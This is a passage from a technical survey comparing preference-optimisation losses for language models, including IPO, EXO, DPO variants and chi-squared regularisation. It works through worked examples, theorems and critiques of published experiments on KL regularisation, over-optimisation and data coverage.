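With a single label, the observed share is 1 even if the true share is 0.8. IPO's margin is then 0.50 instead of 0.30, while DPO's is infinite instead of 1.39. IPO limits the error but does not detect that the label is unreliable. If the label favours the worse response, IPO still learns a margin of 0.50 in the wrong direction.

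Azar and colleagues work out the full policy for two responses when the reference model is uniform and every annotator prefers the first. The first response always beats the second and ties with itself, so its win rate against µ is 3/4, and the second's is 1/4. The margin is therefore 0.5/τ and the winner's probability is σ(0.5/τ):

| τ | Winner's probability, IPO | KL from reference, IPO | Winner's probability, DPO | KL from reference, DPO |
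|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.0003 | 1 | 0.69 |

Under IPO, τ moves the policy anywhere between the reference model and near-certainty. Under DPO it has no effect on the optimum.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that IPO sets the same finite target for every pair. The target may be too large when one response is only slightly better than the other, and too small when it is far better. In theory, repeated comparisons correct this, because averaging them recovers each response's win rate. But with one label per pair, the only averaging comes from the network treating similar responses alike.

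The policy may also still prefer the rejected response after reaching the target. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a pair with zero IPO loss remains wrongly ranked if the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the chosen one by more than 1/(2τ). Length alone can easily produce such a gap. If each token has probability 0.8, a 200-token response has a log-probability about 22 nats lower than a 100-token response. If the longer response is the chosen one and 1/(2τ) is 5, its log-probability is still about 17 nats lower after the policy reaches the target. Whether this is a fault depends on the policy's purpose, since a policy that must stay near its reference model cannot reverse all of that model's strong preferences.

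### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested the two losses on bandit problems, in which the policy chooses among a few fixed responses without a prompt. The policy had one adjustable score per response, the reference model was uniform, and each experiment ran for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds.

The first dataset contained three comparisons: A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. DPO moved all the probability to A at every value of τ, while IPO kept the policy spread out when regularisation was strong. Solving the IPO equations gives neighbouring responses a margin of 1/(3τ). At τ = 1 the probabilities of A, B and C are therefore 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23, and at τ = 0.1 they are 0.964, 0.034 and 0.001.

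In another dataset, one response never won a comparison. DPO drove its probability to zero at every τ, while IPO lowered it by an amount that depended on τ. Azar and colleagues consider this case less harmful than a single response taking all the probability, but much more common. When there are many possible responses and few labels, most responses appear once or twice, and many never win.

They reproduced that situation with 1,000 responses and 1,000 random comparisons. Annotators were indifferent between all responses, so the correct policy was the uniform reference model and every pattern in the data was noise. DPO concentrated on a few responses that happened to win their comparisons and pushed those that happened to lose to probabilities as low as e⁻⁵⁷. Changing τ had little effect on this. IPO also failed at low τ but came close to uniform as τ grew. In a version with 100 responses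 and between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, both methods approached the correct policy with more comparisons, but IPO needed only a fraction as many. The test's design favours IPO because the correct policy is the reference model, so the results show that IPO resists noise but not that it learns real preferences better.

The last experiment used four responses, three of which form a cycle: A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. D beats all three. The table shows the probability that each row's response beats each column's, and the row's average across all four columns, counting a response against itself as a tie.

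| | A | B | C | D | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1, IPO favoured D, which loses to no other response, while DPO favoured A. They attribute DPO's choice to its use of log-odds, which inflate A's 99 per cent win rate against B. They also report that raising τ brought IPO, but not DPO, close to the uniform policy.

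If all pairs are equally common in the data, DPO's exact optimum does not produce these results. A Bradley-Terry fit to such data ranks responses by their average win rate, which puts D first. All the preferences lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the fitted rewards are finite, and a large τ should bring DPO close to uniform as well. Uneven sampling or incomplete training may explain why the results differ from the exact optimum. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than the unanimous cases, where theory and experiment agree.

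The same table shows how much IPO depends on the data distribution. IPO needs no Bradley-Terry assumption, but it uses win rates, which depend on the opponents in the dataset. If B made up 70 per cent of the responses and the others 10 per cent each, A's win rate would be 0.79 and D's 0.73, so IPO would favour A, although D still beats A three times out of four. When preferences contain cycles or uneven gaps like these, collecting responses from a different model can change which response IPO favours, even if no annotator changes their mind.

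### When the optimum is unique

Theorem 2 of the paper shows that the IPO loss has only one solution if µ and the reference model can produce exactly the same responses and the search covers only policies over that set. If each response has its own adjustable score, the loss is then a quadratic function of the scores. It curves upwards in every direction except the one in which all the scores rise by the same amount. Raising them equally doesn't change the policy, so there is a single best policy and no other local minimum where training could get stuck.

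Without the condition, there can be infinitely many solutions. In an example from Azar and colleagues, three responses are equally likely under the reference model, but the data compare only the first two. The loss fixes only the ratio of those two probabilities. If the first response always wins and τ = 1, the ratio is e⁰·⁵, or 1.65. Probabilities of 0.42, 0.25 and 0.33 minimise the loss, and so do 0.062, 0.038 and 0.90.

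Language models are always in this second situation, because any dataset contains only a tiny share of the responses a model could give. IPO therefore has the same gap as DPO, described in the previous section. At τ = 0.17, for example, policies P and Q from that section both have an IPO loss of zero, though Q mostly produces unlabelled responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out more generally that IPO controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not how far each one moves from the reference model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits the squared loss with regularising the policy towards its reference. This is correct for the ratios within labelled pairs but not for the rest of the distribution, so IPO can prevent infinite margins without preventing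 likelihood displacement.

### IPO on language models

Azar and colleagues left testing IPO on language models to future work. Rafailov and colleagues ran an early test in their over-optimisation study, which compared DPO with IPO and one other loss on Reddit summaries. At the same β, IPO generally ended at a lower KL divergence and lost less quality during training. The 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no over-optimisation under IPO. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately under all three losses, so IPO's finite target did not prevent over-optimisation in a weak model.

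The lower KL is hard to interpret because the same β does not impose the same restraint in different losses. Rafailov and colleagues wrote the IPO loss as (βh − 1)², which sets the target at 1/β, twice the usual 1/(2β). The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives it as (βh − ½)². This has the usual target, but its gradient is β² times that of (h − 1/(2β))², or a hundredth as large at β = 0.1. The smaller loss of quality is better evidence for IPO than the lower KL, though it comes from a single dataset with GPT-4 as the judge.

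Software introduced a larger discrepancy. In the derivation, the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. In 2024, the documentation for *DPO Trainer*, part of Hugging Face's open-source training library TRL, stated that its IPO loss averaged over tokens instead, "as per the paper". But Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, including Azar, point out in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (2024) that the IPO paper does not discuss averaging.

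The choice between summing and averaging changes what τ means. At τ = 0.1, the summed loss sets a target margin of 5 nats for the whole response. The averaged loss sets a target of 5 nats per token, or 1,000 nats in total if both responses are 200 tokens long. To keep the total at 5, a developer would have to raise τ to 20. Someone who copies τ from the summed version into the averaged one therefore unknowingly removes most of the restraint.

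Grinsztajn and colleagues derive a justification for averaging. They replace the reference model with a length-normalised version, in which a response's probability is proportional to the geometric mean of its token probabilities. They then solve the usual KL-regularised problem for that version and convert the solution back. The resulting loss is the ordinary one with every log-ratio divided by the response's length. Averaged IPO is therefore a consistent method, but it optimises a different objective from Azar and colleagues' original one.

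Grinsztajn and colleagues compared summed and averaged IPO by training Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries for two passes through the data. The best β was 0.01 for summed IPO and 0.3 for averaged IPO. These values set targets of 50 nats per response and 1.7 nats per token. For a 40-token summary, the second target is about 67 nats in total, so the two tuned versions had similar target margins. They ended with similar rewards. For most of training, averaging gave higher rewards at a given length, but by the end it also led to more reward hacking, with summaries that ended in long runs of punctuation. The same held for DPO. A reward model both ranked the training pairs and scored the results, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would judge the summaries.

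In August 2026 TRL still offered IPO, and Hugging Face had added a length-normalised version of DPO. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives a batch size of 90 and a learning rate of 0.01 for reproducing the IPO paper's setting. Those values come from the 1,000-response bandit. The learning rate is 10,000 times the one the documentation gives for DPO on language models, so it is not a sensible starting point for training a language model with IPO.

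## The EXO loss and the direction of the KL divergence

The derivations of DPO and IPO start from the formula for the best policy and assume that training can reach that policy. In *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) proposed efficient exact optimisation (EXO), a loss for policies that cannot reach it. EXO aims to move the policy in the same direction as RLHF at every step. Ji and colleagues also argue that DPO approximates the best policy less well than RLHF does, because DPO minimises a forward KL divergence while RLHF minimises a reverse one.

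### RLHF as a reverse KL to the optimal policy

The first section rewrote the RLHF objective as

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt)

and used this to find the optimum. But the identity holds for every policy, including poor ones, so maximising the objective is the same task as minimising KL(π ‖ π_opt), and the two gradients differ only by a factor of −β. In the three-response example at β = 1, the reference model scores 0.70 on the objective and the optimal policy scores 1.03. The difference of 0.33 is exactly KL(π_ref ‖ π_opt). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives DPO from the same identity.

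Descriptions of DPO conflict because they refer to two different comparisons. The penalty compares the policy with the reference model, using a reverse KL in the objective behind both DPO and EXO. The fit compares the policy with the optimal policy, and DPO and EXO use opposite directions of the KL for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) associates DPO with concentrating on a few high-reward responses because of its penalty, while Ji and colleagues associate it with spreading probability too widely because of its fit. Changing the divergence in the penalty changes which policy is optimal, as *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) points out, but changing the divergence in the fit does not.

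### Deriving the loss

Ji and colleagues split the regularisation strength into two factors, β = β_π · β_r. They replace the policy in the objective with a tempered version, proportional to π to the power β_π times π_ref to the power 1 − β_π, and weight the penalty by β_r. The tempered policy's log-ratio is β_π · u plus a constant for each prompt. At the optimum this log-ratio equals r/β_r plus a constant, so u equals r/β plus a constant, which is the usual optimum at strength β however β is split. RLHF with PPO corresponds to β_π = 1 and DPO to β_r = 1.

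The split can still affect training. With β fixed at 0.05 on a dialogue task, EXO's win rate over the supervised model ranged from 76.5 to 83.5 per cent across four splits. The best split used β_π = 0.5 and β_r = 0.1. GPT-4 judged only 100 prompts per setting, so chance could explain much of this range.

To avoid computing Z(x), EXO draws K responses from the reference model and defines two distributions over those K responses alone, one from the policy and one from the rewards:

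p(i) = exp(β_π · u_i) / Σ_j exp(β_π · u_j)

t(i) = exp(r_i/β_r) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β_r)

The EXO loss is the KL divergence from p to t:

L = Σ_i p(i) · log(p(i)/t(i))

Suppose K = 4 and the reference model produces A, A, B and C from the three-response example. At β_r = 1, the targets t are 0.08, 0.08, 0.22 and 0.61. A policy that still equals the reference model has p = 0.25 for each, which gives a loss of 0.36. The true divergence is 0.33, so the estimate is already close.

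Many datasets contain only labelled pairs and no rewards. In that case K = 2, β_r drops out and β_π plays the part of β. With z = βh, the policy's share for the chosen response is p = σ(z). The label would make the target 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one, but the loss would then be infinite for any p below 1. Ji and colleagues therefore smooth the labels to 1 − ε and ε, with ε = 0.001 in their experiments:

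L = p · log(p/(1 − ε)) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/ε)

Swapping the two distributions gives DPO. The KL divergence from the label to the policy is (1 − ε) · log((1 − ε)/p) + ε · log(ε/(1 − p)), which becomes −log σ(βh) as ε goes to zero. *f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) derives both losses this way, but uses the names "forward" and "reverse" the other way round. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) also obtains DPO from a divergence between two preference probabilities, by letting the true reward gap go to infinity.

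### The two limit theorems

Theorem 3.2 of Ji and colleagues' paper states that, as K grows without limit, the gradient of the EXO loss approaches the gradient of the reverse KL from the tempered policy to the optimum at strength β_r. This is also the gradient of the RLHF objective, up to a factor of −1/β_r. The theorem holds for any parameter values, so the policy need not be able to represent the optimum.

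For β_π = 1, the proof uses the fact that the ratio π/π_ref has an average of 1 over responses drawn from the reference model, because the policy's probabilities add up to 1. The sum of K such ratios is therefore close to K when K is large, and the sum of the terms exp(r/β_r) is similarly close to K · Z. Substituting both into the loss gives the average of (π/π_ref) · log(π/π_opt) over responses from the reference model, which equals KL(π ‖ π_opt).

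Theorem 3.3 concerns a generalised DPO loss, −Σ_i t(i) · log p(i), which uses K responses and targets t(i) from a reward model. As K tends to infinity, the gradient of this loss approaches that of the forward KL, KL(π_opt ‖ π).

Both divergences are zero only when the two distributions are equal, so a policy that can represent the optimum has the same best solution under both. The direction affects the final result only when something prevents training from reaching that solution. Ji and colleagues argue that this is always the case for language models, citing a 2021 proof by Lin and colleagues that models which generate text token by token cannot represent every distribution defined by scoring whole responses. The optimal policy is defined in this way. Hu and colleagues, who proved that DPO and RLHF can have different optima under constraints, also compare the difference between the two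 methods to that between forward and backward KL.

### Mode-seeking and mean-seeking fits

A small example shows what each direction does. Suppose a policy must produce a two-word greeting in Spanish or German, but has to choose the two words independently. The optimal policy nearly always keeps to one language, which the restricted policy cannot do unless it gives up the other. The best fits are:

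| Greeting | Optimal policy | Forward-KL fit | Reverse-KL fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| buenos días | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| guten Morgen | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| buenos Morgen | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| guten días | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.045 |

The forward KL is large if the fitted policy rarely produces one of the common greetings, so the best fit covers both languages but produces a nonsensical mixture 49 per cent of the time. Researchers call this behaviour mean-seeking or mode-covering, where a mode is a region of high probability. The reverse KL penalises the mixtures heavily and the loss of German only lightly, so the best fit concentrates on Spanish. Researchers call this mode-seeking.

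Ji and colleagues prefer the reverse KL because users see what the policy produces, and variety is useful only if the responses are good. They acknowledge that a mode-seeking method needs a reward model whose highest-scoring responses really are the best. The example also exaggerates the restriction. A real language model chooses the second word given the first, so it could represent this optimum exactly, and both directions of the KL would then give the same fit. The theorems do not establish how far a real model falls short of its optimum, which determines how much the direction matters.

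### The gradient for one pair

For a labelled pair, the derivative of the EXO loss with respect to p is

log(p/(1 − p)) − log((1 − ε)/ε)

The first term is z, because p = σ(z). Multiplying by dp/dz = p(1 − p) gives

dL/dz = p(1 − p) · [z − log((1 − ε)/ε)]

The loss is lowest at z = m, where m = log((1 − ε)/ε), so the target margin is h = m/β. At ε = 0.001, m is 6.9, and the target margin is 13.8 nats at β = 0.5 and 69 nats at β = 0.1. Like IPO's target, this margin is finite even when a pair's labels are unanimous.

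The finite target comes from the smoothing and not from the direction of the KL. If DPO used the same smoothed labels, its slope would be p − (1 − ε), which is zero at the same z. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes to widen the margin, which is the negative of its slope in z, at ε = 0.001:

| z = βh | DPO | DPO with smoothed labels | EXO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0008 |
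| −5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| 6.9 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | −0.001 | −0.0001 |

The losses differ most on pairs that the policy gets badly wrong, where DPO's gradient is largest. EXO's gradient nearly vanishes there because the reverse KL weights each response by the share the policy gives it, and the policy gives the chosen response almost none. At z = −10 the gradient is about 2,200 times smaller than at z = 0. The smaller gradient could help if the label is wrong, but if the label is right, EXO barely corrects the error. Every pair starts at z = 0, close to where EXO's gradient is largest, so a pair reaches the flat region only if training on other pairs drives its margin far below zero.

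EXO's target also restrains the policy less than IPO's. Once z passes 6.9, the EXO loss can rise by at most 0.001, however large the margin becomes, while IPO's squared error keeps growing. EXO therefore stops widening the margin at the target but does little to reduce it if training on other pairs pushes it past the target.

The gradient with respect to the model's parameters is β · dL/dz times [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)], where the bracketed difference is the same as in DPO. Like the DPO loss, the pairwise EXO loss has the same value for policies P and Q, although Q moved most of its probability to unlabelled responses in the earlier example. Using more responses per prompt does not fully solve this, because adding the same constant to all K log-ratios leaves p unchanged. The reverse KL in Theorem 3.2 would penalise Q, but the loss on labelled pairs does not, so likelihood displacement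 remains possible.

### The original experiments

Ji and colleagues first repeated the film-review test from the original DPO paper, with β_π = 0.1 for both DPO and EXO. At the same KL divergence from the reference model, EXO reached a higher reward than DPO when both were trained on labelled pairs, and a higher reward than DPO and PPO when all three used a learned reward model.

They also varied K in the versions that used a reward model. EXO's results began to converge as K rose from 4 to 8. DPO did better with four responses than with pairs, but worse with eight than with four. This is the most direct evidence for their theory, because a larger K brings the DPO loss closer to a true forward KL, but it comes from a single task with one setting of β.

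The experiments trained Pythia-2.8B to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and to produce helpful dialogue (Anthropic-HH). The table gives win rates in per cent, judged by GPT-4, against the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model and against the chosen responses in the dataset. Best-of-128 is best-of-n sampling with n = 128.

| Method | TL;DR, vs SFT | TL;DR, vs chosen | HH, vs SFT | HH, vs chosen |
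|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, labelled pairs | 57.0 | 30.5 | 58.0 | 37.0 |
| EXO, labelled pairs | 83.0 | 55.0 | 73.0 | 51.0 |
| PPO | 77.0 | 52.0 | 66.5 | 52.0 |
| DPO, reward model, K = 4 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 75.5 | 49.0 |
| EXO, reward model, K = 4 | 88.5 | 64.0 | 83.5 | 60.0 |
| Best-of-128 | 83.5 | 60.0 | 86.0 | 63.0 |

GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts for each method, running each comparison twice with the order of the responses swapped. With 100 prompts, the sampling error on a single win rate is about four or five points, which is far too small to explain the 26-point gap between DPO and EXO on TL;DR preference pairs. The 8-point gap on the dialogue task in the reward-model setting could be chance.

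Ji and colleagues also trained ChatGLM2-6B to follow instructions, with a reward model fitted to 83,000 human-labelled pairs. EXO beat its closest competitor by 10 points according to GPT-4 and by 5 points according to human annotators, who judged responses to 100 instructions.

The ranking of the methods evidently depends on the quality of the optimisation as well as the direction of the KL. PPO optimises the reverse KL, yet on dialogue it won 66.5 per cent of comparisons with the SFT model, while DPO with a reward model won 75.5 per cent.

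### Whether the direction explains the gain

The largest gains came from labelled pairs, where K is 2. The theorems offer little support in this case because their proofs replace a sum of K ratios with its expected value, and a sum over only two samples can be far from that value.

When trained on pairs, EXO can miss the RLHF optimum even if the policy can represent it. Suppose a share q of annotators prefer one response, and no other pairs involve either response. EXO's average loss over their labels is then lowest at z = (2q − 1) · m. For q = 0.8 and ε = 0.001 this is 4.1, which corresponds to a preference probability of 0.98. DPO's minimum is at log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, which corresponds to the true probability of 0.8. EXO's formula has the same form as IPO's optimum, with m/β in place of 1/(2τ). EXO overshoots because it compares the policy with single labels and treats each as nearly certain.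 The error disappears if the targets are the true preference probabilities, which a perfect reward model would supply. EXO is therefore "exact" when it has many samples and a given reward, but not when it is trained on noisy pairs.

The DPO baseline also looks weak. Ji and colleagues trained DPO and EXO with the same settings on the text tasks: β_π = 0.5, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and one pass through the data. The tuning results they report for β_π and β_r come from EXO. The same β and learning rate have different effects in different losses, so using identical settings does not make the comparison fair. DPO's win rate against chosen summaries was 30.5 per cent, half the 61 per cent that Rafailov and colleagues reported against human-written ones. However, Rafailov and colleagues used a larger model and tuned the sampling temperature, which Ji and colleagues fixed at 0.8. The dialogue tests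 are more comparable, since both groups trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's conversations. The original DPO model improved on the chosen responses in those tests, but Ji and colleagues' DPO model beat them only 37 per cent of the time.

Label smoothing is a less likely explanation. Ji and colleagues used it for EXO but did not test DPO with it. However, at ε = 0.001, smoothing changes DPO's slope by at most 0.001, which has almost no effect until z approaches 6.9. EXO also did better in the comparison with a reward model, where both methods used the same soft targets and needed no smoothing. On TL;DR, EXO beat the SFT model in 88.5 per cent of comparisons, and DPO did so in 70.0 per cent. Smoothing does matter within EXO, where ε sets m and thus the strength of the push at every margin.

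Han and colleagues varied the direction gradually, using a family of divergences with a parameter α that gives EXO as α approaches 0 and DPO as it approaches 1. They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue pairs, with ε = 0.001. The win rate changed smoothly with α and was highest at α = 0.1, near the EXO end, where it was more than 20 per cent higher than DPO's. This supports Ji and colleagues' result, but it is not an independent replication because Han and colleagues adopted Ji and colleagues' training settings. They also copied the DPO and EXO win rates in their main comparison from the earlier paper.

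In their later experiments, on base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the best values of α were at the opposite end, close to DPO. They were 0.99 for three of the models and 0.925 for the fourth. These runs replaced the log-ratios with length-normalised log-probabilities and used no reference model, so they do not compare DPO and EXO in their original forms. However, they suggest that the better direction of the KL divergence depends on the setting.

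*Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) provides a more independent test, training each method with seven learning rates and three random seeds. A Mistral model judged the responses against GPT-4's on two sets of general instructions, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The first experiments trained on Nectar, a dataset of ranked responses from several different models. With Llama-3.1-8B, EXO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.5 per cent and DPO's was 33.7; on Arena-Hard the figures were 52.9 and 60.3. EXO also trailed DPO on both benchmarks with Mistral-7B, although those results varied widely between seeds. In another experiment, which trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own responses, EXO and DPO were about level, at 64.8 and 64.2 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and 74.9 and 75.9 on Arena-Hard.

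This pattern fits EXO's derivation, which assumes that the responses come from the reference model. Nectar's do not, which may have put EXO at a disadvantage. The test also fixed β at 0.01 for every method, so EXO might do better with a value tuned for it. At that β and ε = 0.001, the target margin is 691 nats, too large to restrain anything in practice. The formula printed for EXO omits ε, which would remove the finite target, though the experiments used the implementation in the TRL library. Still, EXO's large lead over DPO did not reappear once both methods had a tuned learning rate. The weak DPO baseline probably explains much of the original gap. The case for the reverse KL remains strongest where a reward model scores several of the reference model's own responses.

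## What the regularisation strength controls when the data are fixed

In RLHF, β multiplies a KL divergence estimated from the policy's own samples. The DPO, IPO and pairwise EXO losses also contain β, but they don't use such an estimate. On a fixed dataset, their β directly scales only the margins on labelled pairs, and a small KL follows only if those pairs represent what the policy goes on to produce. Researchers often describe β as if it had the same effect in both settings. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, states that DPO "implicitly incorporates the KL regularization" with strength β, which is true of the objective from which DPO is derived.

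### One regulariser behind several losses

Predicting which of two responses an annotator chose is a binary classification problem, with βh as the score. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) use this to write many offline losses in one form, the average of f(βh) over the labelled pairs. The function f must slope downwards at zero, so that training starts by widening the margin. The family includes DPO, IPO and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), a 2023 method whose original version also had a supervised term.

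| Loss | f(z), with z = βh | f''(0) divided by −f'(0) | Effect on a large positive margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | 1/2 | keeps widening it, ever more weakly |
| Exponential | e⁻ᶻ | 1 | keeps widening it, ever more weakly |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | 1 | narrows it once z exceeds 1 |
| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − z)² | 1 | stops at z = 1 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | 0 | stops at z = 1 |

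Near the reference model all margins are small, and a second-order expansion shows what each loss does there:

f(βh) ≈ f(0) + f'(0) · βh + ½f''(0) · β²h²

For DPO, the expansion is 0.69 − βh/2 + β²h²/8. The linear term favours a wider margin, and the quadratic term penalises margins of either sign. Averaged over the data, the quadratic term is the loss's implicit regulariser, and the third column of the table gives its strength relative to the linear term. DPO therefore initially behaves like IPO with half the β, if IPO has the form shown here. The expansion for SLiC has no penalty because the hinge is linear around zero, so its restraint comes entirely from the kink at z = 1.

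The expansion is exact for IPO but accurate only near z = 0 for DPO. At z = 1, the DPO loss is 0.313 and the approximation gives 0.318. At z = 4, the loss is 0.02 but the approximation gives 0.69, because the actual loss has almost no quadratic penalty at that point.

Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of a KL penalty is proportional to the average gradient of this squared margin, h², when both responses are fresh samples from the policy. The offline regulariser uses responses from the dataset instead. It agrees well with the KL penalty at the start of training, when the policy still resembles the reference model, provided the data also came from that model.

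### When the squared margin is small and the KL is large

Suppose annotators compare only responses A and B and split evenly between them:

| Response | Reference model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4995 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.4995 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.99 |

A and B have lost the same proportion of their probability, so the margin between them and its square are both zero. The KL divergence from the reference model is 6.8 nats. The DPO loss is at its minimum for both this policy and the reference model, and changing β does not alter this.

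The offline regulariser can also be large when the KL is small, because it is sensitive to changes in the probability of responses that the policy would almost never produce. If a rejected response's probability falls from 0.001 to 10⁻²⁰ and the other responses keep their relative proportions, the margin is 39 nats and its square is about 1,500, but the KL is only 0.001.

Tang and colleagues also built a reference distribution from three bell curves, let the policy differ from it only by a shift c, and measured the squared margin on data from three other bell curves. Both the KL and the squared margin were lowest at c = 0, but the squared margin also had local minima at values of c far from zero, so gradient descent on it could settle at a policy with a high KL.

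Tang and colleagues' test on a real language model is more reassuring. They trained a 700-million-parameter model on human-labelled summaries and recorded the squared margin and the KL during training. With a large β, the two rose together. With a small β, the squared margin grew quickly and was a poor guide to the KL. In the region where they rose together, the KL ran from about 0.3 to 30 and the squared margin from about 0.03 to 3. Tang and colleagues take this as a warning that a small change in the squared margin can bring a much larger change in KL. That is true in absolute terms, but both quantities grew about a hundredfold, so the squared margin was still a usable guide to the KL there.

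### Over-optimisation measured against KL

To see how the regularisation strength β affects quality, Tang and colleagues adapted the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to relabel the summarisation data and judge the results, and trained much smaller policies for 20,000 steps with six losses and a range of β. The win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. Every loss reached about the same peak win rate at about the same KL, but the β at the peak was near 1 for the two squared losses and near 10 for most of the others. When they trained on the original human labels and had PaLM-2 judge 2,000 summaries, almost all the losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and again performed about equally.

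β and training time were partly interchangeable in these runs. For most values of β, some number of steps led to any given KL and win rate. At β = 0.01 DPO passed the peak easily, and at β = 100 it had trouble reaching it. In practice, then, β largely sets how fast the policy moves away from the reference model, and the developer's decision to stop determines how far it gets.

Rafailov and colleagues, whose Pythia models showed the same rise and fall, also tested whether a developer could detect the decline from the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, neither loss nor preference accuracy had much relation to win rate. For IPO, accuracy had a weak positive relation to win rate, but only because larger models did better on both; among models of the same size, there was no relation. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* helps to explain this. It proves that if the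 DPO loss is within e of its lowest possible value, preference accuracy is within √(2e) of the best achievable. An excess loss of 0.02, for example, means accuracy is at most 20 percentage points below the best achievable, but this guarantee covers only pairs drawn from the data distribution.

Response length was one source of over-optimisation. It accounted for more of the variation in log-ratios in the smaller models and in those held to a lower KL. A length penalty changed the curve of win rate against KL, but the win rate still peaked and then fell as KL increased.

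In a toy experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to choose among three actions at each step. They first trained it to imitate one preferred sequence, then trained it on a single preference pair. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, both the preferred and the rejected sequence lost probability, and some sequences absent from the data gained a substantial share of it.

### Coverage

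How much harm this does depends on how well the labelled responses represent those of the policies that training might produce. If the pairs come from the reference model, one measure of this is the coverage coefficient of a policy:

C(π) = E[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], averaged over the policy's own responses

A stricter version uses the largest ratio for any response instead of the average. For both versions, lower is better and the minimum is 1. In the three-response example from the first section, the optimal policy at β = 1 has C = 1.75, and a policy that always gives response C has C = 1/0.2 = 5.

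All-policy coverage requires C to be small for every policy in the class that training searches, while single-policy coverage requires this only for one good policy, used as the benchmark for the result. A language model can't realistically meet the first condition, because some policies always give a response that the reference model almost never gives. The second condition is much weaker but still demanding. C is at least e raised to the KL divergence, so a good policy 10 nats from the reference model has a coefficient of at least 22,000.

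*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) argues that DPO needs the all-policy condition to converge to the best policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that this condition is not enough when the policy class cannot represent the true rewards. In its example, even with unlimited data, preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model and a perfect optimiser, DPO can raise the expected reward, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending only on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

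Many developers use preference pairs written by a model other than the reference model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) points out that the coverage ratio must then use that other model's probabilities in the denominator. So a policy can stay close to its reference model and still be poorly covered by the data.

### Why a KL penalty is too weak

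A good offline method should need only single-policy coverage. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue that a KL penalty cannot achieve this because it does not track how wrong the learned reward may be.

If the learned reward differences have a root-mean-square error of ε on pairs of responses from the reference model, then by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality their average error on responses from another policy π is at most about ε · √C(π). Here C(π) = 1 + 2χ², where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is defined as half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference model's responses. A chi-squared penalty therefore increases with the amount by which a policy's reward may be overstated.

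The KL grows far too slowly to do the same. Suppose the reference model gives a response once in a million times, and the learned reward for that response is 1 too high. If that is the only error, ε is 0.001. A policy that gives this response 10 per cent of the time has C = 10,000, and the formula correctly gives its error as 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1. The policy's KL is 1.06 nats. If the response were a million times rarer under the reference model, C would rise to 10 billion but the KL would rise only to 2.4 nats.

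The same weakness appears in the optimal policies. As the first section showed, overrating a response by 1 can multiply its odds by 22,000 under a KL penalty with β = 0.1. Under a chi-squared penalty with rewards between 0 and R, the optimal policy multiplies a response's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, which is 11 for R = 1 and β = 0.1.

The argument concerns the reverse KL in the RLHF objective. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains guarantees with a forward KL under single-policy coverage, in the simpler setting of contextual bandits.

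### The χPO loss

Huang and colleagues turn the chi-squared penalty into a loss by the route that led to DPO. Their objective subtracts both β · χ² and β · KL from the expected reward. Write z for the probability ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Each response then contributes to the combined penalty π_ref times

½(z − 1)² + z log z

The derivative of this expression is z + log z. At the optimum, no shift of probability between responses can improve the objective, so for every response

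r(x, y) = β(z + log z) + a constant for each prompt

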